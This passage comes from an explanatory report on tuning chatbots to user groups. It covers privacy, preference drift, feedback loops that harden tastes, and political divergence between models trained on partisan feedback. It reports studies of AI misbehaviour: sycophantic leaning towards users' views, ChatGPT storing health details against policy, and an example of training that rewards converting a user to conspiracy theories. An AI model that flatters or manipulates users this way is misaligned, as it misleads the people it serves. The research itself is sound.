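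A congregation or a trade union can debate a question and choose someone to speak for it, and its members can leave. People in a statistical cluster usually don't know that it exists or who else is in it. Even if each person's choices deserve deference, it doesn't follow that 60% of a cluster have the right to choose for the other 40%.

A defender of groups could reply that a shared model imposes the majority's choices on an even larger population, and that clusters are only used to predict what their members want, not to represent them. This is fair as long as people can see and correct the prediction. If they can't, the prediction affects them much as a decision made in their name would.

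Clusters can also reveal things about people that they never disclosed, a problem of what scholars call group privacy. If 90% of a cluster's members have diabetes, placing someone in it amounts to guessing that they have diabetes, even if they have never mentioned it.

### Consent and European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their preferences, health or economic situation. Sorting identifiable users by what they seem to want fits this definition, even if the groups have no names. The GDPR allows profiling if a company has a legal basis for it, such as consent. It sets stricter rules for special categories of data, including health, religion, political opinions and ethnic origin. It also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects,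 a restriction that would matter more for a loan than for the tone of a chatbot's answers.

Chatbots already collect information that could be used to build such profiles. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the memories that ChatGPT stores about its users to personalise later conversations. The study examined 2,050 memories from 80 participants who had obtained their data under the GDPR. ChatGPT had created 96% of these memories without an explicit request from the user, such as "remember" or "note that".

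By the researchers' count, 28% of the memories contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained data from the special categories. 52% described something psychological, such as a goal, a belief or a fear of failure. ChatGPT had stored health information about 35% of the participants, although OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not remember sensitive details unless users ask it to. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o classified the memories, and it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on the legal categories.

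Most of the memories were accurate, but some included things the user hadn't said. One person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that they liked Nirvana. That guess is harmless, but a similar one about religion could put somebody in the wrong group.

Users can read and delete their ChatGPT memories, so they have more control over them than they would over a cluster they can't see. But the people users mention have no such control. In *ChatGPT knows everything about its users*, an October blog post responding to press coverage of the study, Werdmuller (2026) suspects that chatbots profile those people too.

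Poole and Jahanbakhsh hold that value profiles should be used only with informed consent that people can withdraw. Withdrawing is harder once a profile has helped to train a group's model. Deleting the profile stops the system from using it to personalise that person's answers, but what the model learned from their choices stays in its weights and still shapes the answers the rest of the group gets.

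## How do a group's learned preferences drift or harden?

A developer fits a group's model to past feedback, but the group keeps changing. Its preferences drift when what it wants, or the system's estimate of what it wants, changes over time. They harden when a mild preference becomes a strong one.

Four processes can produce drift. Suppose a group has 100 members, 60 of whom prefer short answers, and a year later the share is 75%:

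| Process | Example | What would show in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Members change their minds | 15 people who liked long answers come to like short ones | The same people choose differently between the same kinds of answers |
| Membership changes | 20 of the 40 who liked long answers leave, so 60 of the remaining 80 like short ones | The group's average moves, but nobody who stays chooses differently |
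| The system's estimate goes stale | The true share has reached 75%, but the system still works with 60% | The model predicts new choices less well than it predicted old ones |
| The system changes what members want | A year of short answers gives 15 people a taste for them | People's choices move towards the answers they have been getting |

A developer can't always tell from feedback alone why a group's preferences changed. A member who has come to prefer short answers makes the same choices whether the cause is a new job or a year of short answers from the chatbot. To separate the two causes, the developer needs to compare similar people who got answers of different lengths over the same period. The developer also gets no feedback from people who have stopped using the chatbot, or about long answers if the model has stopped offering them.

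*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) points out that even one person's chat history can fit several different sequences of preferences. It therefore tests models on simulated users, whose preference changes are known because the benchmark generates them.

### How often do people change their minds?

Li, Paranjape and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks to make the simulation realistic. Participants described a new experience they had planned, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 experiences that went ahead, between two and five of the ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of those ratings might have changed without the experience, but everyday preferences seem to shift within weeks. General wishes about how a chatbot should behave seem more stable, since most PRISM-X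 participants still endorsed theirs after 22 months.

A group's average preferences should change less than its individual members' preferences do, because events like a promotion, a diagnosis or a new baby push people in different directions. The whole group shifts when something affects its members together, such as a new programming language or a change in the law. But a steady average can hide many people who no longer belong in the group, such as novice programmers who have become experts.

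Logs of what people click on are plentiful but harder to interpret. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analysed 1,554 cases of sustained interest in a category. In 77% of them the person kept returning to the category, and in 13% the interest faded. A platform that keeps recommending the same category would also bring people back to it, so the 77% mixes stable taste with the platform's influence. Sudden bursts of interest are hard to interpret too, since they may reflect a passing need or the start of a lasting interest.

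There are several ways to put a number on drift. *MEMOIR* (2026) compares successive periods by the mix of categories a person chose, their average rating, and the share of items that were new to them. It labels the top quarter of users as high-drift, so a quarter of any population would count as high-drift, however stable it was. Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, a system for personalised review summaries, add up every change in a user's weights:

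total drift = Σₜ (sum of the absolute changes in the weights from round t − 1 to round t)

If someone's weights on price and quality go from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.2, and then back, the absolute changes add up to 0.8. Comparing only the first and last rounds would give zero.

### A loop that turns 60% into 86%

Suppose a group prefers short answers 60% of the time, and each round moves its taste a tenth of the way towards the answers it gets:

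new taste = old taste + 0.1 × (share of answers that were short − old taste)

If the model always gives the favorite, taste goes from 60% to 64% in the first round, and then keeps rising. The table compares this with two other policies:

| Round | Always the favorite | Favorite 90% of the time | In proportion to taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 64% | 63% | 60% |
| 5 | 76% | 72% | 60% |
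| 10 | 86% | 80% | 60% |
| 20 | 95% | 86% | 60% |

The example assumes that exposure makes people like something more, at the same rate for everyone, that nothing else affects their taste, and that the system measures taste perfectly. If people got bored with short answers instead, the loop would correct itself. The result also depends heavily on the rate, which is invented. If each round moved taste only a hundredth of the way, ten rounds would take it from 60% to 64%.

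Always giving the favorite is close to what ordinary training would produce. With the drift penalty from the earlier example (β = 0.1), training on a 60/40 split would make the model give short answers about 58 times as often as long ones. Grouping also gives each group its own feedback loop, so two groups that start at 60% and 40% would be 72 points apart after ten rounds, up from 20.

Choosing each member's answers in proportion to their own taste keeps the group's average steady, but individual tastes can still diverge. Suppose the group's average preference for short answers is 60%, and each member gets one answer per round. A chance run of short answers increases a member's taste for them, which brings more short answers. In the long run, about 60% of members would want only short answers and 40% only long ones, with the average still at 60%. Giving everyone the group's 60/40 mix prevents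 this, because it keeps moving each member's taste back towards 60%.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied a more general version in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. In their simulations, a user's interest in an item rises a little after each click and falls each time the user ignores it. They proved that, under mild conditions, interest in any item the system never stops showing eventually becomes extreme. Among the practical strategies they simulated, interests became extreme fastest when the system knew them exactly and always showed the top items. This happened more slowly with learning algorithms that sometimes tried other items, and most slowly with random recommendations. Better prediction can therefore make the feedback loop worse. It is less clear whether real people behave this way, because the studies of real platforms reviewed in the paper have conflicting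 results.

Chatbots may have a similar effect. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examined WildChat and found that the diversity of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly and lastingly after some new GPT versions were released, though in some cases it rose. New versions also attract new users and new uses, so the timing is only suggestive evidence that the models caused these changes. Users all shared the same models, so if there is a feedback loop, it can start without dividing users into groups.

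### Why approval won't reveal the problem

At the start of the example, always giving the group's favorite matches members' taste 60% of the time, while answering in proportion to their preferences matches it 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). After ten rounds, always giving the favorite matches their taste 86% of the time. A developer who tracked approval would conclude that the system was learning what the group wanted.

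*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that training can reward this kind of influence. In its example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a believer. The system loses 100 points of reward for the first one it shows him and gains 100 for each later one, because Bob now likes them. A system that maximises his total approval over more than two steps, scoring each step by what he wants at the time, will therefore convert him.

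Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but the same rule would keep someone who started as a believer from changing their mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. The mathematics can't determine which influence is unwanted, because the same loop could describe what most people would call learning, such as a beginner reading technical answers until they come to prefer them.

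### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, made the original argument about departures. Users who get poor results are more likely to leave, so their group supplies less data, the next model serves it worse, and more of its members leave. In their model, each group's size follows

users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers

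Suppose two groups each gain 1,000 users a month, but the first keeps 90% of its users from month to month and the second keeps only 50%. The groups settle at 10,000 and 2,000 users, so the second group makes up only a sixth of all users even though it receives half of the newcomers. If retraining on feedback that comes mostly from the first group cuts the second group's retention to 40%, the second group shrinks to about 1,670 users.

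Meanwhile, the averages improve, although nobody is getting better answers. The share of all users who stay each month rises from 70% when the groups are equal in size to 83% when they have 10,000 and 2,000 users. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) makes the same observation about overall accuracy, which can rise because the badly served group makes up a shrinking share of users.

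Retraining can turn a small chance difference between groups into a large one. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a classifier that at first served two groups of 1,000 equally well. Chance fluctuations gave one group slightly less data, retraining favored the other, and after 500 rounds the group with less data had almost disappeared.

Their remedy is worst-case training, which gives more weight to the examples on which the model does badly. Unlike Ramesh and colleagues' method, it doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. They tested it on an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American and Standard American English, with feedback from 1,000 online workers. When tweets in African-American English were the minority, the remedy raised the median satisfaction of people typing them from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5. The share who said they would keep using the system rose from 70% to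 85%, while results for the other dialect fell slightly. However, the workers were copying tweets assigned to them, and the researchers simulated the growth and decline of the groups from the workers' answers rather than observing people leave.

Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case training has a serious weakness. It gives weight to anything the model gets wrong, so it can't easily distinguish a neglected minority from noise or deliberately bad data. Fairness rules may also fail. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) found that the best rule depends on why people leave, and in one of its examples none of the four rules it tried kept the groups represented.

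Separate models stop the groups from competing over one set of answers, but members of the same group can still compete over theirs. In the earlier example, 120 of the 300 religious parents wanted advice to return to work. If half of them give up on the chatbot, the share of the group wanting advice to stay at home rises from 60% to 75%. The group then looks more united, and training its model on their feedback gives less weight to the 60 remaining parents who want advice to return to work.

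### Do personalised models narrow what people get?

The loop can occur only if a system narrows its answers to fit the user. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models for this in August with a set of tests called PRISK. They gave each model either no personal information, a user profile, memories of past conversations, or both the profile and memories.

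To measure narrowing, they combined 50 profiles with 100 requests for advice. They collected all the options that the models suggested for each request, about 20 on average, marked which would be useful to each person, and counted how many of those the model included. To measure sycophancy, a language model judged how far an answer leaned towards the user's preferences compared with a general answer, with 100 meaning no lean. These are averages over the 13 models:

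| What the model had | Useful options it included | Sycophancy score (100 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 81% | 87 |
| Profile | 43% | 31 |
| Memories | 55% | 67 |
| Both | 40% | 25 |

The profile harmed the answers more than the memories did. When the researchers reversed the preference in a profile, 94.8% of the answers switched to the opposite side. Asking the models to consider first whether they needed the personal information raised the share of useful options by 6 to 14 percentage points in the five models tested, but the share remained far below its level without personal information.

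These scores probably overstate the harm. A person may prefer three well-chosen options to 16, and an answer without personal information is close to the general one almost by definition. The study used synthetic memories and tested each model at a single moment, so it shows that models narrow their answers but not that anyone's taste hardened as a result. It also used individual profiles. A group profile has less detail, which might reduce the narrowing, but a developer would apply it to everyone in the group, including people it doesn't fit.

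Models also give way during a conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), people debated a controversial topic for at least ten minutes with a chatbot that started out on the opposite side. On a five-point scale, the chatbot's position moved by 1.19 points on average, or 1.48 if it had personal information about the user. People's own opinions moved by 0.87 and 0.93 points, not much more than the 0.75 points among those who only read a statement. Over ten minutes, then, the user changed the model more than the model changed the user. If such conversations later serve as training data, the user will seem to have approved of a position that was mostly their own. (Training on approval has its own pull in this direction, as Kirk and colleagues found when they measured sycophancy in PRISM-X.)

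### Five days of advice

The best evidence on how people change over several days comes from Google DeepMind. In *Tailored to you* (September 2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three versions of a chatbot that gave relationship advice. One version had no personal information, one received summaries of earlier sessions, and one received a profile based on a long survey. The 992 people who completed the study talked with the chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days.

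People's ratings of how close they felt to the chatbot, how competent it was and how useful it was each rose by about 0.15 points per session, at much the same rate whether or not the chatbot was personalised. Akbulut and colleagues therefore attribute the changes mainly to repeated exposure. But every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't separate the effect of exposure from that of other things that changed over the week, such as the daily topic or growing familiarity with the questions.

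Personalisation did make some difference. After the first session, people with either personalised version were less willing to follow the advice than people without personalisation, although this gap later narrowed. The version that used summaries had no summaries yet, so its instructions to personalise may have caused the gap. The number of personal details people shared with this version also rose by about 0.25 per session over the week, compared with 0.16 without personalisation.

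This suggests that a shared model could change its users about as much as a group-specific one, at least in how they feel about it. But the study measured attitudes to AI and advice, not whether people came to prefer the kind of answers they received. It also lasted only five days and personalised each person's chatbot through instructions, without training on feedback. A model retrained on a group's reactions for a year could have effects that a study this short wouldn't reveal.

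### Can models tell that someone has changed?

HorizonBench tests whether a model can detect a change in preference that a user never announces. One simulated user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, then prefers direct frameworks. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. The model has six months of her conversations, including one about the new job, and must choose the best of five answers.

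Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 25 models, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and ten models did worse than random guessing. Scores can fall below chance because the benchmark keeps only questions that five models had got wrong without the history. When the models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated answer 29.2% of the time, compared with an expected 25% if errors were spread evenly. They were also 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Failing to update is therefore a consistent but fairly small problem, and most of the errors come from the general difficulty of using such a long history.

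Newer models still have trouble with changed preferences. On 200 questions about such changes, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5%. Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help either model, but adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11. Asking users may be the simplest way to learn about a change. The benchmark's answers aren't always obvious, though. Given the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority of annotators picked the intended new preference on only 87% of the 60 questions they checked.

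*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) adds a control group, the roughly 10% of its simulated users who never change. This would expose a system that detects drift where there is none. Both tests follow individuals, and tests on changing groups would also need to track who joins and leaves. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that the field lacks real-world benchmarks for long-term change.

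### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to give recent feedback more weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) introduced a version of DPO that does this. If each week's feedback counts 90% as much as the following week's, all past feedback combined counts as much as ten weeks of new feedback. A group that makes five comparisons a week would then never have the equivalent of more than about 50 to learn from, which undermines the main reason for forming groups. Discounting is right when members have changed their minds for their own reasons, but if the system changed their minds, it gradually discards the evidence of what they wanted before.

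Recent messages may also leave out what matters. When Li, Paranjape and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 only the ten most recent messages, its accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.8%. Learning directly from people's reactions may work better. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports that a small model won more than 85% of comparisons with its original version after 50 interactions with a user who had fixed tastes, and that it unlearned a preference when the user reversed it. A group could supply 50 interactions far more easily than one person could.

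Reassignment suits a novice who has become an expert. It takes little computing, since the system only has to compare the person's recent choices with each group's model. But as the example with Ivo showed, two comparisons are too few to place someone reliably. Reassignment can also hide drift, because moving everyone who changes makes each group look stable. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, studied users who choose between services that each retrain on their own users. They proved that the only stable outcomes are segmented, with each type of user at a single service. If group models work similarly, mixed groups won't stay mixed for long.

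A drift alarm tells the developer when to update. Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *WASP*, give each user an adapter and measure "surprise", which is how much worse the adapted model predicts the latest data than the base model does. They keep a running total that never falls below zero:

total = max(0, previous total + latest surprise)

When the total reaches a threshold, the system updates the adapter and resets the total. With a threshold of 1 and surprises of 0.2, −0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the total goes from 0.2 to 0, then 0.6, then 1.3, which triggers an update. A higher threshold saves computation but delays updates.

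The method is designed for individuals and would need care with groups. If 10% of members have a surprise of 0.5 and the rest have −0.1, the average is −0.04 and the alarm doesn't go off. A developer would therefore have to monitor smaller sets of members as well. People who have left can't set off the alarm either. In the hardening loop, the group becomes easier to predict every round, so surprise falls when there is most reason to worry.

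Deliberately varying the answers weakens the loop itself. In the example, giving the other kind of answer 10% of the time limits members' taste for the usual kind to 80% after ten rounds, instead of 86%. At first, this lowers the match with members' taste only from 60% to 58%. PREFER selects review sentences partly at random but reduces the randomness as it learns, so it would offer the least variety to the people who have used it longest. Jiang and colleagues warn that random exploration in recommender systems can speed up hardening by finding the items most likely to hook a user. They find that a steady supply of new items works better. A chatbot always produces new answers, but it may keep giving them the same style and slant.

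Variety can also reveal the cause of drift, which the other remedies can't. Suppose a developer gives a randomly chosen tenth of a group a 60/40 mix of short and long answers, and gives everyone else only short ones, the group's favorite. If the preference for short answers stays at 60% in the first set and reaches 86% in the second, the system caused the change. If it reaches 86% in both, something else caused it. The drawback is that the developer knowingly gives some people answers they are less likely to want. That is easy to justify for the length of an answer, but much harder for medical advice.

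## Could group-tuned models come to hold different values?

When two groups each have their own feedback loop, their models can become very different. How much that matters depends on what the models differ about.

### Style, facts and value judgements

Suppose members of two groups ask whether their city should raise its minimum wage to $20 an hour. Their models' answers could differ in three respects:

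| | First group's model | Second group's model |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Three bullet points | A friendly paragraph |
| Factual claim | The rise would cost the city 5,000 jobs | The rise would cost almost no jobs |
| Value judgement | The city should refuse, because keeping jobs matters most | The city should agree, because full-time workers deserve a decent living |

Differences between the groups' answers count as value fragmentation only if they are systematic and concern value judgements. A chatbot rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so two people may get different advice by chance. The groups' answers therefore have to differ more than repeated answers to the same person do.

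Disagreement about facts is a separate problem, and in some ways a simpler one, because evidence can show that one of the models is wrong. Competing chatbots already disagree in this way. *@Grok Is This True?* found that when Grok and Perplexity checked the same social media posts, one rated a claim true and the other rated it false 13.6% of the time. Some of those claims must have been hard to judge, since human fact-checkers agreed only 64% of the time.

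Choosing what to emphasize involves both facts and values. Two group-tuned models might both give accurate figures, but if one dwelt on job losses and the other on poverty, readers would come away with different ideas of what matters. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote liberal or conservative summaries of historical events by changing only the framing, tone and emphasis.

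Conditional advice, such as "if you care most about jobs, oppose the rise", is easier to defend because it doesn't imply that jobs should come first. Two groups' models could be consistent on every statement of this kind and still recommend different things, which is closer to personalisation than to fragmentation. But this requires that the model state the condition and that the user actually hold the value.

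### Opposite audiences for copies of one model

In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) tested whether feedback alone can split a model in this way. They used OpinionQA, a dataset of multiple-choice survey questions that records how Democrats and Republicans answered, and picked the 500 training questions on which the parties differed most. A language model wrote eight candidate answers to each question, and 50 simulated users per question each marked the best and the worst.

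One copy of the model learned from the feedback of users who were about 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other learned from a group with those shares reversed. The researchers used DPO to train an adapter for each copy, so the copies differed only in whose feedback they had learned from.

The simulated feedback was more partisan than real feedback would be, because each simulated user favored the available answer that was most popular in their party. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans choose A over B. A real audience that was 90% Democratic would choose A 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), and one that was 90% Republican would choose it 34% of the time. In the experiment, the figures would be 90% and 10%. Törnberg and colleagues describe the design as a stress test and don't claim that real audiences are this divided.

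They then asked both copies 160 new questions with large partisan gaps, without any information about the user. The table shows how often the copies chose different answers. The gentler training went through the data once instead of twice and took steps a third as large:

| Model | Main training (average of five runs) | Gentler training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | Not tested |
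| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 3.8% |

Some of this is chance, since two copies trained on the same audience would also differ a little. The direction of the differences is better evidence, because in all five runs with each model, the copy with mostly Democratic feedback chose answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. If the direction were random, all five runs of any one model would come out this way about 3% of the time.

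The political lean was much smaller than the number of changed answers suggests. An answer's margin is its support among Democrats minus its support among Republicans. The update rates Törnberg and colleagues report for the main training imply that the copies' average margins differed by only about 2.4 to 4.5 percentage points. In the example above, a single switch from B to A would change the margin by 80 points. Many of the switches must therefore have offset one another or been between answers with similar margins.

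The split extended to topics left out of training. The researchers divided the questions into four areas: foreign policy, economics, government and media, and culture and immigration. They left one area at a time out of training, then tested the copies on it. Qwen's copies still differed on 34% to 40% of those questions, depending on the wording of the prompt, and kept at least about two-thirds of their political lean. Mistral's copies differed consistently along party lines only on economics, and the differences between GPT-OSS's copies varied with the topic and the prompt. The foreign policy test had only eight questions, so the results for individual areas are rough.

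The Qwen result suggests that tuning a model on a group's feedback about taxes could also change the model's answers about immigration, even if no one in the group ever rated an answer on immigration.

### Pooling as a remedy

If separate feedback drives models apart, mixing the feedback should keep them together. Törnberg and colleagues tried this with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by replacing part of each copy's audience with people drawn from the whole survey population:

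| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The researchers ran each condition only once, but another of their tests used the same settings as the first row with a different random seed. The copies differed on 26.9% of questions instead of 31.9%, so chance can evidently move these figures by about five points. The 28-point fall with full pooling is much larger than that, and is convincing even from single runs. The finding that more feedback from the same audience increases the split is less certain, because the copies differed on 20.6%, 26.9% and 32.9% of questions with 10, 20 and 50 simulated users, which are steps of only about six points.

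Pooling all feedback also removes the reason for having groups, since the majority would again decide the answer for everyone. A developer could instead pool feedback on politics and keep feedback on style separate for each group. But feedback on one political topic can change answers on another, so the developer would have to decide what counts as political and pool all of it.

Someone also has to choose the population whose feedback is pooled. If 80% of a company's users are Democrats, pooling all their feedback tunes every user's model to a largely Democratic audience. Törnberg and colleagues point out that pooling shifts the political question to whose preferences define the shared target, and they want public participation and independent oversight in answering it. To keep different companies' models from diverging, they suggest shared reference data and common tests, though they acknowledge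 that companies have commercial reasons to keep their data private and please their existing users.

### Do people choose models by their politics?

The split could reinforce itself if people with different politics also prefer different models. In a companion experiment that Törnberg and colleagues draw on, 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and then picked one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Claude. The partisan gap in choices was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in a later one where participants earned money for accurate answers.

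Most people (71%) also returned to a model they had preferred before. Half the participants saw the systems' real names and half saw neutral labels. The reported figures imply repeat rates of about 77% with names and 65% without, so brand loyalty explains only part of this tendency.

Sorting can be much stronger when a bot's politics are obvious. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), people could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking bot. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

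To see what happens when choice and training affect each other repeatedly, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four models over 100 rounds. Every user and model has a position between −1 (left) and +1 (right). Users tend to choose models close to their own position, and a number α sets how strongly. After each round, every model moves:

new position = old position + η × (audience's average − old position) − λ × old position

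The second term pulls a model towards its own audience, and the third pulls it back to the centre. In the main simulation, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01.

A smaller version has two equally large types of user, at −0.4 and +0.4, and two models that start slightly apart, at −z and +z. While z is small, the right-hand model's users have an average position of about 0.4αz. The gap between the models grows if 0.05 × (0.4α − 1) is greater than 0.01, which requires α to be above 3. With α at 4, the models end up at about −0.26 and +0.26, and 89% of each type of user chooses the nearer one. With α at 2, the models move back together. Increasing λ to 0.05 raises the threshold for α from 3 to 5.

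The companion experiment leaves unclear whether real users are above or below the threshold. Törnberg and colleagues estimate α at 1.0 to 4.0, depending on the task and on how different the models seemed to participants. Their main simulation used 4, the top of that range, and the models spread out. Models that started slightly to the left or right mostly kept their order. When they shuffled the feedback so that no model learned from its own audience, the models hardly separated. The researchers conclude that the spiral is possible but not inevitable.

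One link remains untested. Nobody has checked whether people given the two trained copies, without labels, would notice the difference and choose accordingly.

### From rival models to groups inside one service

Törnberg and colleagues studied separate models that people choose between, so only some of their results apply to a single service that sorts its users with an algorithm.

The training result applies most directly, because a company might use the same design for its user groups, with one base model and a DPO-trained adapter for each. How much the adapters would differ depends on who is in each group. If programmers who like brief answers are 55% Democrats and everyone else is 45% Democrats, the two groups in the 70/30 example would choose A 52% and 48% of the time, which is hardly a political difference. Groups formed from people's feedback on political answers could be far more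 divided, perhaps more than the audiences of any two rival chatbots.

Brand loyalty doesn't carry over to groups within one company's service, but the spiral can still occur without it. A service that keeps moving users to whichever model best predicts their choices sorts them more consistently than they would sort themselves, since people also care about price and quality. Dean and colleagues found that only fully segmented outcomes were stable in a similar setting. However, the remedy is easier to apply within one company, which already holds all its groups' feedback and can pool it without negotiating.

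Keeping everyone on one model doesn't guarantee shared values either. In another test, Törnberg and colleagues trained a single copy of each model on balanced feedback in which every prompt labeled the user a Democrat or a Republican. Switching the label then changed Mistral's answers on 19% to 24% of new questions, but Qwen's on only 3% or 4%. In the main experiment, Qwen's copies had separated most and Mistral's least. With one run per model, this reversal may be a coincidence. Still, a company that puts the group's name in the prompt could end up with as much fragmentation as one that trains separate adapters, and the split would be harder to see.

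### Chatbots that already adjust to the user

Today's shared chatbots show some of this behavior without any deliberate grouping. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. In most of them, a simulated user first revealed a view over several messages, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the replies from 0 to 10. For abortion, 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases, and for climate change 10 is the scientific consensus:

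| System | Abortion: refused to take a position | Abortion: lowest and highest average position, by type of user | Climate change: average for strong sceptics and strong believers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 and 8.40 | 9.98 and 10.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 and 8.21 | 9.97 and 10.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 and 8.35 | 9.97 and 10.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 and 4.05 | 6.78 and 8.35 |
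| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Few answers, moderate on average | 9.82 and 9.94 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | None | 9.47 and 10.00 |

The systems' factual answers mostly stayed the same across groups of users, but their value judgements changed. All six also matched the user's taste on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, which shows that they could adapt. Timoneda attributes their restraint on other questions to developers' policies. Refusal rates also differed between groups. On abortion, Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of those to everyone else. The scripted users had stated their opinions at length just beforehand, which few real users do.

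A model's average political score can hide differences in how it answers different users. Timoneda compared two releases of Grok on abortion and scored refusals at the midpoint. Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72. But when Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users, it averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3 stayed between 3.9 and 4.7. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) report in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that standard bias tests partly measure how a model adapts to the kind of person who seems to be testing it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that answers vary between people and disappear, and that companies keep changing the models, so outsiders can't easily check later what a model told different users.

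Stored memories are a weaker cue for a model than a conversation about abortion. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested six GPT and Claude models on questions about the 2026 midterm elections. The models answered each question from a fixed set of ten articles, with or without a one-sentence memory about the user. A memory that the user liked a certain publisher raised the chance of that publisher appearing among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. A memory that the user was a Republican shifted the first three citations to the right, equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about one of every five answers. The shift for Democrats was smaller and not significant, and a memory of the user's occupation had no significant effect.

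### Princeton's audit of real accounts

Real accounts contain years of miscellaneous conversation instead of one clear sentence. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports on 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine in the last four days before the midterms. A browser extension submitted each political question to a participant's own account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models then rated the partisan slant of every answer from −3 to +3, without being told which answers were personalised.

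Repeating the questions without memory shows how much answers vary by chance. An answer with memory differed from one without by 0.12 standard deviations (about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) more than two answers without memory differed from each other. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party (p < 0.05).

This effect is small. If slant follows a bell curve, an answer with memory would lean further toward the user's side than one without about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions that asked for voting advice gave it outright. The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasize, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* did find large changes in citations. The findings probably differ because few people's memories name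 a favorite newspaper.

The results are preliminary, and the researchers say the numbers may change. The audit may also understate total personalisation, because ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and rough location even with memory off. The audit tested a shared model that uses notes about individuals, so it can't show what a year of training on separate groups' feedback would do.

### Do chatbots bring people together instead?

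A shared model could instead make people's opinions more alike. The best-known case for this is John Burn-Murdoch's analysis in the Financial Times in March 2026, which concluded that chatbots nudge people away from extremes and towards moderate views that match expert opinion. According to James Rosen-Birch, a critic writing in UnHerd (2026), simulated users discussed politics with several chatbots, and Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new opinion as 80% of their old one plus 20% of the chatbot's answer.

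If that description is right, the formula produces much of the convergence by itself. Suppose two users stand at 0 and 10 on some scale, and a chatbot tells both of them 6. If each moves 20% of the way towards that answer, they end up at 1.2 and 9.2, so the gap shrinks from 10 to 8. Any other answer would also shrink it to 8, as long as both users got the same one. If the chatbot instead gave answers closer to each user's own position, such as 3 and 8, the gap would shrink only to 9. Rosen-Birch objects that the study Burn-Murdoch cited for the 20% figure tested models instructed to persuade people, and that the analysis ignores sycophancy.

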